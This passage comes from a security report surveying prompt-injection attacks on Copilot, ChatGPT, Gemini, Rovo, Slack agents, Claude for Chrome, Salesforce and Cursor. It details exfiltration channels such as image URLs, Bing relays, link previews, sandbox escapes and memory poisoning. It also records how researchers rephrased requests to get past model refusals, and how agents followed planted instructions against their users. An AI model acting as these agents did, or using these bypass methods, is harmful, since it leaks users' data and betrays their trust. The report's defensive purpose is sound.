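Varonis had already used this entry point in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, after one click the attacker's server kept sending follow-up instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported CoSnitch, a later Varonis attack on the consumer version that combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability on its servers under CVE-2026-24301.

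The second weakness in SearchLeak was the order in which Copilot displayed and cleaned its output. Copilot wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any HTML, the code that web pages are built from, as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. An image in the answer was therefore live for a moment, and the browser requested it before the wrapping turned it into text. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece as it is displayed.

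The content security policy should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text, and Bing's servers requested it. EchoLeak had used Teams as a relay in the same way. Bing was on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone who read about EchoLeak could have tried this.

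SearchLeak could reach login codes because companies and websites send them by email. In Varonis's demonstration, Copilot looked up a message and put its title in the image address. Many services put the code in the title, and in Varonis's example, the attacker's server would record a title containing a six-digit security code. An attacker who already had someone's password for an outside service could try to log in, wait for the service to email the code, and get the victim to click. The victim would have to click before the code expired, and Copilot's search would have to find a message only minutes old. Password-reset links, which Varonis also lists, often last longer and do not require the attacker to know the old password. Codes from an authenticator app never pass through the mailbox, so SearchLeak could not have reached them.

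The walkthrough Varonis published steals only a title. Varonis states that the attack could also reach the body of emails, meeting notes and indexed files such as salary lists, with the victim's full permissions. Varonis gives no success rate and mentions no use by real attackers.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025 and renamed the Aim Labs research group Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attack chains against Copilot.

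All three demonstrations began as EchoLeak did, with an unread email containing disguised instructions, which Copilot retrieved when an employee asked it an ordinary work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not follow blunt commands but did follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's XPIA protections blocked none of the three, about a year and a half after Aim Labs first reported bypassing them.

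The chains differed in how they sent the data out. In the first, Copilot put the data into the address of an image, the browser loaded the image, and Bing fetched the attacker's address. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a detailed account in Russian, Antipov (2026) points out the resemblance to SearchLeak, which, unlike ReLeak, needed a click.

The second chain did not use the browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, and the planted instructions made it put a link containing confidential data into such a file. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee who noticed something odd could not have stopped it by closing the chat, and a content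 security policy has no effect on requests that Microsoft's servers make.

The third chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in an isolated sandbox, and Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. Cato's researchers got around the isolation, and a program that Copilot ran sent the data directly to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that those agents were vulnerable.

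Another team demonstrated an attack on the sandbox in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published on 6 August. The attack began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then had a live channel into the conversation and could send Copilot a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next. The attacker could therefore learn what data was available before requesting any of it, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to put all the instructions in one email without knowing what the employee's files contained.

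According to Antipov, Cato's researchers found the three chains partly by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers' average success rates are misleading because attackers can rehearse privately in this way, and agents reduce the effort required.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates the repair of the code interpreter to 17 September, that of the generated files to 11 November and that of the Bing relay to 15 November. The first repair took between four and seven weeks, and the other two took roughly twelve to sixteen. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers and again told customers that they did not need to act.

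### Why the severity ratings disagree

Reports about these flaws mix two severity scales. Microsoft rates each flaw with one of four words, the highest being "critical". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a score from 0 to 10, based on fixed questions such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, whether the harm spreads beyond the faulty component, and how much the attacker can read, alter or disable.

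Varonis wrote that Microsoft gave SearchLeak "a max severity rating of critical". TechRadar reported this as "10/10 critical", which cannot be a correct CVSS 3.1 score, because SearchLeak requires the victim to click and flaws that require action by the victim score at most 9.6. If SearchLeak only let an attacker read data, the CVSS formula gives 6.5 ("medium") when the harm stays within the faulty component and 7.4 ("high") when it spreads to another.

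The US National Vulnerability Database can publish its own score next to the vendor's. Its analysts work from the public description, and it isn't obvious whether Copilot and the mailbox it searches count as one component or two. Varonis stresses what a thief could do with a stolen login code, such as taking over an account, but the CVSS base score leaves out these later steps. Microsoft and Varonis can therefore call a flaw critical while a database lists it as medium, even when there is no dispute about how the attack works.

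The severity score of ReLeak's code-interpreter flaw, CVE-2026-78501, rose from 7.4 to 8.6, according to Antipov. The scoring formula gives 7.4 for a flaw that exposes data across components if the victim must take some action, and 8.6 if not. Most likely, somebody first counted the employee's question to Copilot as an action by the victim and then decided that ordinary use should not count.

A score of 8.6 is the highest that CVSS 3.1 allows for a flaw that only exposes data. CVSS reserves its label "critical" for scores of 9.0 and above, so such a flaw cannot receive it, however valuable the data. Microsoft nevertheless labeled the interpreter flaw critical. EchoLeak's score of 9.3, reported in BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, implies that the scorers also saw some risk of altered data or disrupted service. The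 9.9 given to a separate Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-85885, implies the same. An attacker with an account could use that flaw to gain further privileges. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that Microsoft had repaired it by mid-September without any action from customers.

A company deciding what to fix first will therefore find the scores a poor guide to what an attacker could steal. It also needs them less urgently than usual, because it has nothing to install.

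### What the repairs changed

| Attack chain | Entry | Safeguards that failed | Exfiltration channel | Reported | Repaired | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Email, zero-click | Injection classifier, link removal, CSP, naming of sources | Image, relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak | Link, one-click | Cleaning of output, CSP | Image, relayed by Bing | Date not given by Varonis | Early June 2026 | Critical |
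| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Email, zero-click | Injection classifier, CSP | Image, relayed by Bing | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | No public score at disclosure |
| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Email, zero-click | Injection classifier | Background processing of a new file | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | No public score at disclosure |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Email, zero-click | Injection classifier, sandbox isolation | Direct request from the sandbox | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6, at first 7.4 |

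Microsoft repaired SearchLeak in early June, and by 20 August Cato had reported another theft through Bing. Varonis says the attack needed all three of SearchLeak's weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing any one of them. Microsoft may have fixed the search parameter or the order of cleaning and left Bing's image fetching unchanged, or it may have closed one route through Bing and missed another. In either case, any weakness it left in place could still be used in another attack.

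The routes for exfiltrating data also changed. Both attacks published before ReLeak needed the employee's browser to load an image, so a stricter list of approved domains would have stopped them. Varonis therefore advised security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches web addresses for its visitors as a possible leak. This advice is sound and would have caught the Teams and Bing relays, but it does not address exfiltration through file processing or the sandbox, which is possible because Copilot can now write files and run code.

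Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". This is hard to dispute for the entry stage, since emails disguised as ordinary requests got through in both 2025 and 2026. Copilot as a whole may still have become safer. The old exfiltration routes were closed, and the later attack chains may have taken far more work to find, but neither Ravia nor Varonis reports how many attempts failed before one succeeded or how often the finished attack works. The discoverers also sell protection against such attacks. The number of published flaws in a product partly depends on how many people look for them, so this series can't show that Copilot is weaker than assistants that attract less attention.

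Cato knew of no affected customers when it published ReLeak, but a customer would have had trouble noticing a theft. When a Microsoft server makes the final request, the customer's own network records show at most an employee's browser connecting to Microsoft. Microsoft is best placed to look for past thefts, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers carries more weight than Cato's statement about ReLeak, although Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so.

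In all five chains, a model placed data in a request that went to an outside server. A rule against such requests would have stopped all five, including SearchLeak, where the injection did not come from an email. Microsoft would have to enforce the rule in the browser, Teams, Bing, the software that processes files and the sandbox, and each would need a way to detect that a model had written the address. The rule would also disable some features that people use, such as previews of outside links in documents that Copilot has drafted.

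## Demonstrations against ChatGPT connectors and other workplace assistants

OpenAI has tried a version of the rule that would have stopped all five Copilot attacks. By September 2025, ChatGPT refused to open web addresses that the model had altered to carry data. OpenAI introduced this rule after researchers had taken data from connected accounts in two ways. One of those research teams got around the rule in under two months.

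### A search for API keys in Google Drive

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, made public in August 2025, describes how one document made ChatGPT find the API keys in a connected Google Drive and send them to an attacker. The researchers hid instructions in the document in tiny white text that the model could read but a person would not notice. The attack began when the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary.

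ChatGPT tends to resist requests for sensitive data, so the researchers wrote a cover story that gave an ordinary office reason for each odd step. Posing as the user, they said that the request for a summary had been a mistake and that they were a developer who needed the keys to meet a deadline that day. They described the image as a placeholder that helped the team track its progress. They told ChatGPT to put the keys in the image's address and not to mention the search.

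The first attempt failed because OpenAI's check on image addresses, which it had begun to introduce in December 2023, rejected the researchers' address, which belonged to a service for testing web requests. The researchers then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file hosting service, and ChatGPT loaded it. Azure lets customers log every request for their files, including any text attached to the address, so the researchers' log recorded the keys.

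The check relied on the host's reputation, but an attacker who could read the host's logs could still steal the data. Microsoft runs the servers, but the customer who rents the space gets the log, and anyone can become a customer. A list of trusted hosts therefore doesn't prevent theft by someone with an account on one of them.

OpenAI's later fix restricted the URL instead of the host. *ZombieAgent*, from the network security vendor Radware, reports that ChatGPT can now open a URL only exactly as someone supplied it, and refuses to add anything to it even when told to. OpenAI intended this to stop leaks through both images and the browsing tool. Under this rule, an attacker reading the logs of a trusted host would find only the URL the attacker had written.

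Zenity Labs ran the attack on the live product, using keys its researchers had put in the Drive, and gives no success rate. It calls the attack zero-click because nothing more has to happen after the upload. Radware calls the same kind of entry one-click because the victim has to upload the file. A cautious employee could avoid uploading a stranger's document, but Zenity Labs points out that a malicious insider could add hidden text to documents colleagues already trust.

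### Leaks from the provider's servers

AgentFlayer relied on the user's browser to fetch an image that ChatGPT displayed, but the attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* displayed nothing. It targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes before writing a report. The user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. An attacker sent the user an email about a restructuring package, with instructions that could be invisible to the reader. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both the attacker's email and a genuine one from the HR department. It took a name and home address from the genuine email and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a page with both details in its URL.

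ChatGPT's agent initially refused a plain request to send the data, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's own wish. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The researchers asked the agent which tools it had, studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and then directed the agent to the tool that opens pages. Some requests still failed, and others arrived without the personal details. The attack finally worked when the researchers had the model encode the details first, supposedly to protect them, so that the software making the request handled only a harmless-looking string.

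Radware reports a 100% success rate for that version in repeated tests, without giving the number of tests. The figure excludes the failed attempts before that version. The name and address were the researchers' own test data. An attacker could have sent real ones anywhere, because Radware found no check on the pages the agent could open comparable to the one on images.

A company usually watches for leaks in places it controls, such as the employee's laptop, the browser and the gateway that carries its web traffic. It might catch an image leak there because the employee's browser sends the request. In ShadowLeak, the emails travelled from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and the stolen details travelled from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. Neither transfer crossed the company's network. Google may have recorded the connector reading the mailbox, but the employee had asked it to do that.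 Only OpenAI could have seen the request that sent the stolen details to the attacker.

Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, and continuously checking the agent's actions against the user's request. The second measure, a kind of monitoring that Radware sells, would be stronger, but it has to run where the agent runs or where its tool calls pass. For a hosted assistant, this largely means that the provider has to allow it.

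The researchers reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the ban on altered addresses blocked ShadowLeak.

ZombieAgent, which Radware published in January 2026, worked without breaking the ban on altering web addresses. The researchers' email supplied a web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened these unchanged in the order that spelled out the secret. The attacker could then reconstruct the text from the sequence of requests to their server. Ayush Paul's later attack on Claude's web tool also leaked data through a choice of links.

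The ban slowed exfiltration but did not stop it. Each request could still go to one of 36 addresses, so it could leak one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36). That is far too slow for a folder of contracts but fast enough for a password. In the published version, ChatGPT first converted the text to lower case, which would corrupt most API keys but leave a six-digit login code intact.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary of other coverage, describes the fix as a restriction on opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions. Unlike the earlier ban, this restriction at least depends on where the address came from.

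### What persistent memory adds

ChatGPT's Memory feature stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. OpenAI had expected that attackers might abuse this feature, so it had prevented ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat where it had used a connector and from opening an attacker's address stored in Memory.

Radware found that the first limit worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. Instructions in a shared file could also change that memory. Radware's file planted one rule to find and follow a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and another to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. The second limit did not help because the attacker's addresses stayed in the email.

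From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered anything, even in a new chat. A single careless upload could therefore expose information that the user had not yet typed or received. Running the task before every answer also removes much of the uncertainty about timing that limited EchoLeak. An attacker could presumably change the task by sending another email with the same subject. Closing an exfiltration channel does not delete a rule planted in ChatGPT's stored memories, so someone who suspects an attack has to inspect those memories as well as delete the file.

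The researchers showed that the same access could do harm without any theft. They altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give misleading advice. In another variant, ChatGPT sent the attacker addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the malicious message to each one. It is hard to guess how far the message would have spread, because that depends on how many recipients had connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT and on spam filters, which are good at spotting one message sent to many people.

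BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* advises companies to turn Memory off for teams that do not need it. Turning it off would have prevented the lasting version of the attack but not a one-time theft.

### Shared documents and prepared links

Google's assistant had a weakness, called GeminiJack, much like the one behind EchoLeak. Noma Security found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, which is Google's set of assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, which developers use to build search services.

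The attacker put instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, such as one for the fourth-quarter budgets, the assistant retrieved the attacker's item along with the genuine ones. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the data left through an image request. Cyber Security News' *Gemini Zero-Click Vulnerability Let Attackers Access Gmail, Calendar, and Docs* reports Noma's claim that the attack got past data loss prevention software. Such software typically inspects outgoing mail and uploads, so it can miss data sent in a browser's image request.

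Google had patched the flaw by the time Noma published it in December 2025, and nobody has reported a victim. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, nevertheless contains two incompatible assessments, each based on a different news article about the flaw. One is that no harm occurred, and the other is that somebody exploited the flaw and caused direct harm. A count of thefts based on such databases will probably include some demonstrations.

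Two security companies separately attacked Rovo, the assistant that Atlassian builds into Jira (its ticket tracker) and Confluence (its tool for internal documentation). Customers can connect Rovo to more than 50 other platforms. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) starts the same way as SearchLeak, with the victim clicking a link that has a prompt already filled in. Rovo carried out the attacker's request without a warning. The attacker did not need to know which company the victim worked for, because Atlassian supplied the user's default organisation identifier if the link left it out.

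Varonis emphasises exfiltration through Rovo's research agent, which can browse arbitrary websites in several steps without supervision. The Bugcrowd record describes a simpler method, in which Rovo put the data in an image address. The Hacker News (2026), citing that record, reports that the test extracted a private API key from Confluence, and that the technique was also tried on Jira and on data from connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. These tests are better evidence of what Rovo can access than the list Varonis obtained by asking Rovo what it could read, since models can be wrong about their own tools. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 bounty.

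PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a different entry point, a file with hidden instructions. The user uploaded the file and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo did so, but without asking for approval it also added the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a URL on the attacker's server and opened that URL. A user who came back to the chat later would have seen only sensible suggestions for the tickets.

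This attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting removed Rovo's search tool but left the tool that opens search results, so Rovo could still contact outside websites. An administrator could easily have assumed that the setting prevented this.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number and sent two reminders. It published its findings on 5 August, while the flaw was still open. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm that the flaw had been fixed, or establish whether the July fix affected this route.

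Varonis warns that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. They can block it in individual apps, but The Hacker News reports, citing Atlassian's documentation, that on a site with several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator has blocked it in all of them.

### Leaks through link previews

Slack, Teams, Telegram and similar programs fetch any link in a message to show a preview with the page's title and a picture. If an agent posts messages in one of these programs, planted instructions can make it write a link to the attacker's server with private data in the URL. The program then sends the data to that server when it fetches the link, before anyone clicks.

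*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes how PromptArmor got Slack's own assistant to show a link that contained an API key from a private channel. This 2024 attack still required a user to click the link. At about the same time, Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that link previews would make the click unnecessary. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, noted that developers could already prevent this in Slack by turning off previews for the messages their own app posts.

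Many evidently had not done so by 2026. For *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, PromptArmor set up a public website where anyone could test their own combination of agent and chat program. OpenClaw leaked data through Telegram with the default settings. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that Teams with a Microsoft Copilot Studio agent and Slack with certain bots also leaked data. The website's logs show that preview requests arrived with data attached, but PromptArmor relied on participants to report which agent had written the link. The test also began with a cooperative user, so it measured whether data could leak through link previews, not how often a prompt injection would succeed.

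Link previews can leak data even when a developer has blocked every outbound route in the agent itself, because the chat company's server makes the request. PromptArmor therefore wants chat companies to let customers disable previews in particular channels, and agent developers to use the settings that already exist. For OpenClaw on Telegram, one line in the configuration file turns previews off.

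### A forged click instead of planted text

Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that an attacker could exploit Claude for Chrome without writing anything for the model to read. This browser extension lets Anthropic's Claude act on websites where the user is signed in. In April, the security company LayerX had shown that another extension could send Claude for Chrome any prompt, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine prepared tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

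The extension starts one of these tasks when someone clicks a particular button on Claude's website. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark (The Hacker News, 2026). Any other extension that could run scripts on the site could therefore forge the click. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the May repair limited what a caller could request but not who could make the request.

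Manifold demonstrated the forged click by typing a short script into the browser's console instead of using a rogue extension. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed that the check was missing. This shows that a forged click could trigger a task, but not that an attacker could steal data with it. Anthropic had written the tasks, so the attacker could not tell Claude to look for passwords or where to send them, and neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes a way for the results to reach the attacker. By default, the user also had to approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 when approval was required and 9.6 for users who had let Claude act without asking.

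Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection, which seems wrong. Claude received a genuine prompt from Anthropic and would have been right to follow it, so a model that ignored all planted text would have been just as vulnerable. Anthropic's injection tests therefore have little bearing on this flaw. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which uses the extension's newer name, reports that with all protections on, no attacks succeeded against two of the company's models and 0.3% succeeded against a third.

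Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report of 21 May within a day. It then closed the report, treating the issue as part of ClaudeBleed, which it said had not yet been completely fixed. The forged click still worked in the version current on 14 July.

The approval step gives less protection if an attacker can approve the request. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a related attack by the company Forever Security on Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app. Claude asked for permission, but the request appeared on a web page that the researchers' browser extension controlled, and their script clicked "Allow" every second. Claude then installed a software package that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for a program that steals files. Anthropic accepted the report as valid, said it already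 knew of the problem, and told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch.

Claude shares this weakness with other assistants. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Forever Security used one extension, with two commonly granted permissions, to direct the agents in Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon as well. Each agent followed instructions from a trusted web page that the extension could change.

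### Entries, exits and repairs

| Attack | Entry | Exfiltration channel | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFlayer | Uploaded document | Image loaded by the browser | API keys they had planted in Google Drive | OpenAI banned altered addresses |
| GeminiJack | Shared document, invitation or email | Image request | Access to Gmail, Calendar and Docs data, by Noma's account | Google patched it by December 2025 |
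| RovoBlast | Prepared link | Image request or browsing agent | A private API key in a test | Atlassian repaired it on 8 July 2026 |
| Rovo, second attack | Uploaded document | Tool that opens web pages | Jira tickets and Confluence pages in a test | No confirmed repair by 8 August 2026 |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Page opened by OpenAI's servers | A name and address they had supplied | OpenAI repaired it in early August 2025 |
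| ZombieAgent | Email, or a file that changes Memory | Sequence of unaltered links opened by OpenAI's servers | Test data, one character at a time | OpenAI repaired it on 16 December 2025 |
| Link previews | Any planted text the agent reads | Request by the chat program | Data that volunteers used in a public test | Users or developers must change a setting |
| Claude for Chrome | Forged click | None shown | The start of a prepared task | Not repaired by 14 July 2026 |

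Attackers can combine these entry points and exit routes fairly freely. Attacks using uploaded documents sent data out through an image loaded by the browser in one case and through a server's request in another, and Radware extracted data from ChatGPT by both routes. Fixing one exit route therefore protects against every entry point that leads to it, but attackers can still use those entry points with another route. A company that wants to know where its assistant can send data has to consider the browser, the chat program and the provider's servers, and it can inspect only some of them.

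## Demonstrations against customer-service, CRM and coding agents

Companies use some agents to handle text from strangers, including customer questions, sales enquiries, bug reports and proposed code changes. An attacker can reach such an agent by filling in a web form or opening a support ticket, whereas reaching Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT requires slipping text in among an employee's own mail and files.

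These attacks can work without tricking an employee. Asking an agent to process a new sales enquiry is a normal part of the job, and some agents start work automatically when a message arrives. Microsoft (2026) describes crafted input, whether from a user's prompt or an automatic trigger, as a primary way to steer the agents that companies build with Copilot Studio.

Exposure to untrusted content is one of the three conditions in the "lethal trifecta", and these companies cannot remove it without closing the service. Vetting customers would help only a little, because a genuine customer can plant instructions too. The companies can still limit the other two conditions by restricting which records the agent may read and where it may send them.

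### Customer records by return email

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent monitors an inbox for clients' requests, looks up their earlier projects, chooses a consultant and emails that person the details. Zenity Labs built a simplified replica and connected it to Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) system that stores companies' customer records.

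The researchers then emailed the replica as an outsider would:

1. The first message got the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, the reference files it could consult.
2. The second got it to list its tools, including some internal to Copilot Studio.
3. The third asked for one of the files by name, and the agent sent back all of it, about ten rows.
4. The fourth told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

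Unlike in EchoLeak, no employee took part. The replies came within seconds, and the first two contained the names needed for the later messages.

The agent sent the records with the same email tool it used for its work, so a content security policy would have made no difference. Because the agent only needed to email colleagues, restricting the tool to the company's own addresses would have prevented the theft without disrupting the service. Zenity Labs instead advises companies to specify which addresses may trigger an agent, which is hard for an inbox that new customers write to.

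The researchers describe this as exfiltrating the company's entire CRM, but their test did not go that far. They estimate that an agent can leak about 100 rows of a knowledge file at a time. At that rate, a database of 50,000 customers would take 500 emails to extract. An attacker could automate the requests but would have to get different records each time, and hundreds of replies to one stranger would be easier to notice. The researchers did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had other safeguards.

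Zenity found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, says they are at risk of leaking their internal tools. A stranger might be able to contact these agents, but the figure does not show how many could read customer records or send email, or how many would have followed a stranger's instructions. They are probably a small share of the platform's agents, since Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* cites a Microsoft figure of over 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio.

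### Planted cases and leads in Salesforce

Salesforce designed its assistant, Einstein, to resist planted text. When Einstein looks up records, ordinary software displays them on the screen and the language model does not read them. But Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* reports that the records stay in the conversation, and the model reads them if the employee asks a follow-up question.

Many companies let customers open a support case by email or through a public web form. Only a case's subject line reached the model behind Salesforce's Einstein, and Salesforce limits subject lines to 255 characters, so the researchers split their instructions across the subject lines of four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records of a search, so the planted cases could stay out of sight. When an employee asked for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, Einstein overwrote the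 contact details of every customer.

The researchers call the attack zero-click, though it depends on an employee asking those two common questions in order. It also works only if an administrator has added an action that lets Einstein update contacts. Salesforce supplies this action ready-made but does not turn it on by default.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity showed a version of the attack that would be more useful to a thief. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Einstein replaced each customer's address with one at the attacker's domain and kept the original as an encoded alias. The attacker could then see whom each message was for and presumably forward it so that neither side noticed. The company, rather than Einstein, would send the data out every time it emailed a customer, and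 the messages could include password-reset links if the company's other systems took addresses from the CRM.

ForcedLeak, which Noma Security published on 25 September 2025, extracted records directly. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, through a public form on which people such as conference visitors leave their details. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker put instructions in the form's description field, and an employee later asked Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent followed both the employee's and the attacker's instructions and searched the CRM. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that the planted text mixed harmless instructions with one to collect email addresses and attach them to a request to an outside server.

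Willison's *ForcedLeak* identifies that request as one for an image, the same exfiltration channel researchers had used against ChatGPT in 2023. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked it, but one of the approved domains had expired, and anyone could register it for as little as $5. Noma's researchers bought it, so they did not need a relay such as Teams or Bing. A content security policy checks a domain's name and not its current owner, so a company has to keep renewing every domain on the list or remove it.

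Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* relays advice to check existing leads for unusual entries. This is sensible because planted text can sit in a CRM for months before an agent reads it.

In 2026 Capsule Security demonstrated PipeLeak, another attack that hijacked Agentforce through a lead form. This time the agent emailed the records out, which a list of trusted web addresses does not prevent. longform.social reports that one form submission could extract leads in bulk. Capsule also found ShareLeak, an attack on Copilot Studio, and Microsoft assigned it a CVE number, according to Claw Times.

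### Tickets and error reports on developers' machines

Developers' computers hold unusually powerful credentials because developers need keys or tokens to download private code, run it against databases and install it on the company's cloud servers. These credentials are stored in plain-text configuration files, as Tal notes, so any program running under the developer's account, including a coding agent, can usually read them.

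Build systems, the shared servers that test and release software automatically, need many of the same rights. They run unattended, so nobody is there to enter a second authentication factor. Someone who steals a build system's credentials may be able to alter the software the company sends to its customers. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) explains that a single secret belonging to an OAuth application can let an attacker act as that application inside a company's systems.

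Zenity Labs tested whether an attacker could obtain such credentials through a support ticket. It targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, after connecting it to Jira. Many companies automatically copy tickets from a customer-support system into Jira, so an outsider can create a Jira ticket by emailing the support address. A developer then asks Cursor to deal with the ticket.

Cursor refused the first planted request, which openly asked for API keys, saying that it should not expose sensitive data. The researcher reworded the ticket so that it no longer named what Cursor should look for, and Cursor found an access token in the code repository. The agent could send a credential to an attacker by requesting a web address that contained it or by writing it in a comment on the ticket. If the company's systems copy comments back to the support system, the attacker might receive the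 credential in an ordinary reply from the support desk.

In a second test, the researcher targeted credentials outside the repository, putting dummy keys for Amazon's cloud service in the folder where developers normally keep them. Cursor's External-File Protection was on, but this setting does not prevent the agent from reading external files. Cursor rejected several attempts before a ticket disguised as a troubleshooting request succeeded. The agent found the keys and prepared a web request containing them. The researcher had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking, so the request waited for approval and the keys were not sent. With auto-run on, Cursor would very likely have sent them.

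The model's refusals depended on it recognising a credential from the attacker's description, whereas an editor rule against opening that folder would have applied regardless of the description. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found hundreds of set-ups in which incoming email automatically opens a Jira ticket. Like the figure of 3,000 agents, this is a count of possible entry points. Cato Networks had published a similar attack on Atlassian's own connector in June 2025, also starting with an outsider's support ticket, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

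Attackers can use error reports in the same way as tickets. The service Sentry collects these reports from companies' websites, using a key in each site's public code. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because it only permits sending reports, but a stranger can use it to send a false one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes false reports that included text that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to investigate, the agent installed and ran the attacker's software package.

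Once the package is running with the developer's rights, ordinary code can collect credentials and send them out, even if the model would refuse to. This makes the attack more serious than persuading a model to look for a password. Tenet lists cloud keys and GitHub tokens among the credentials within reach.

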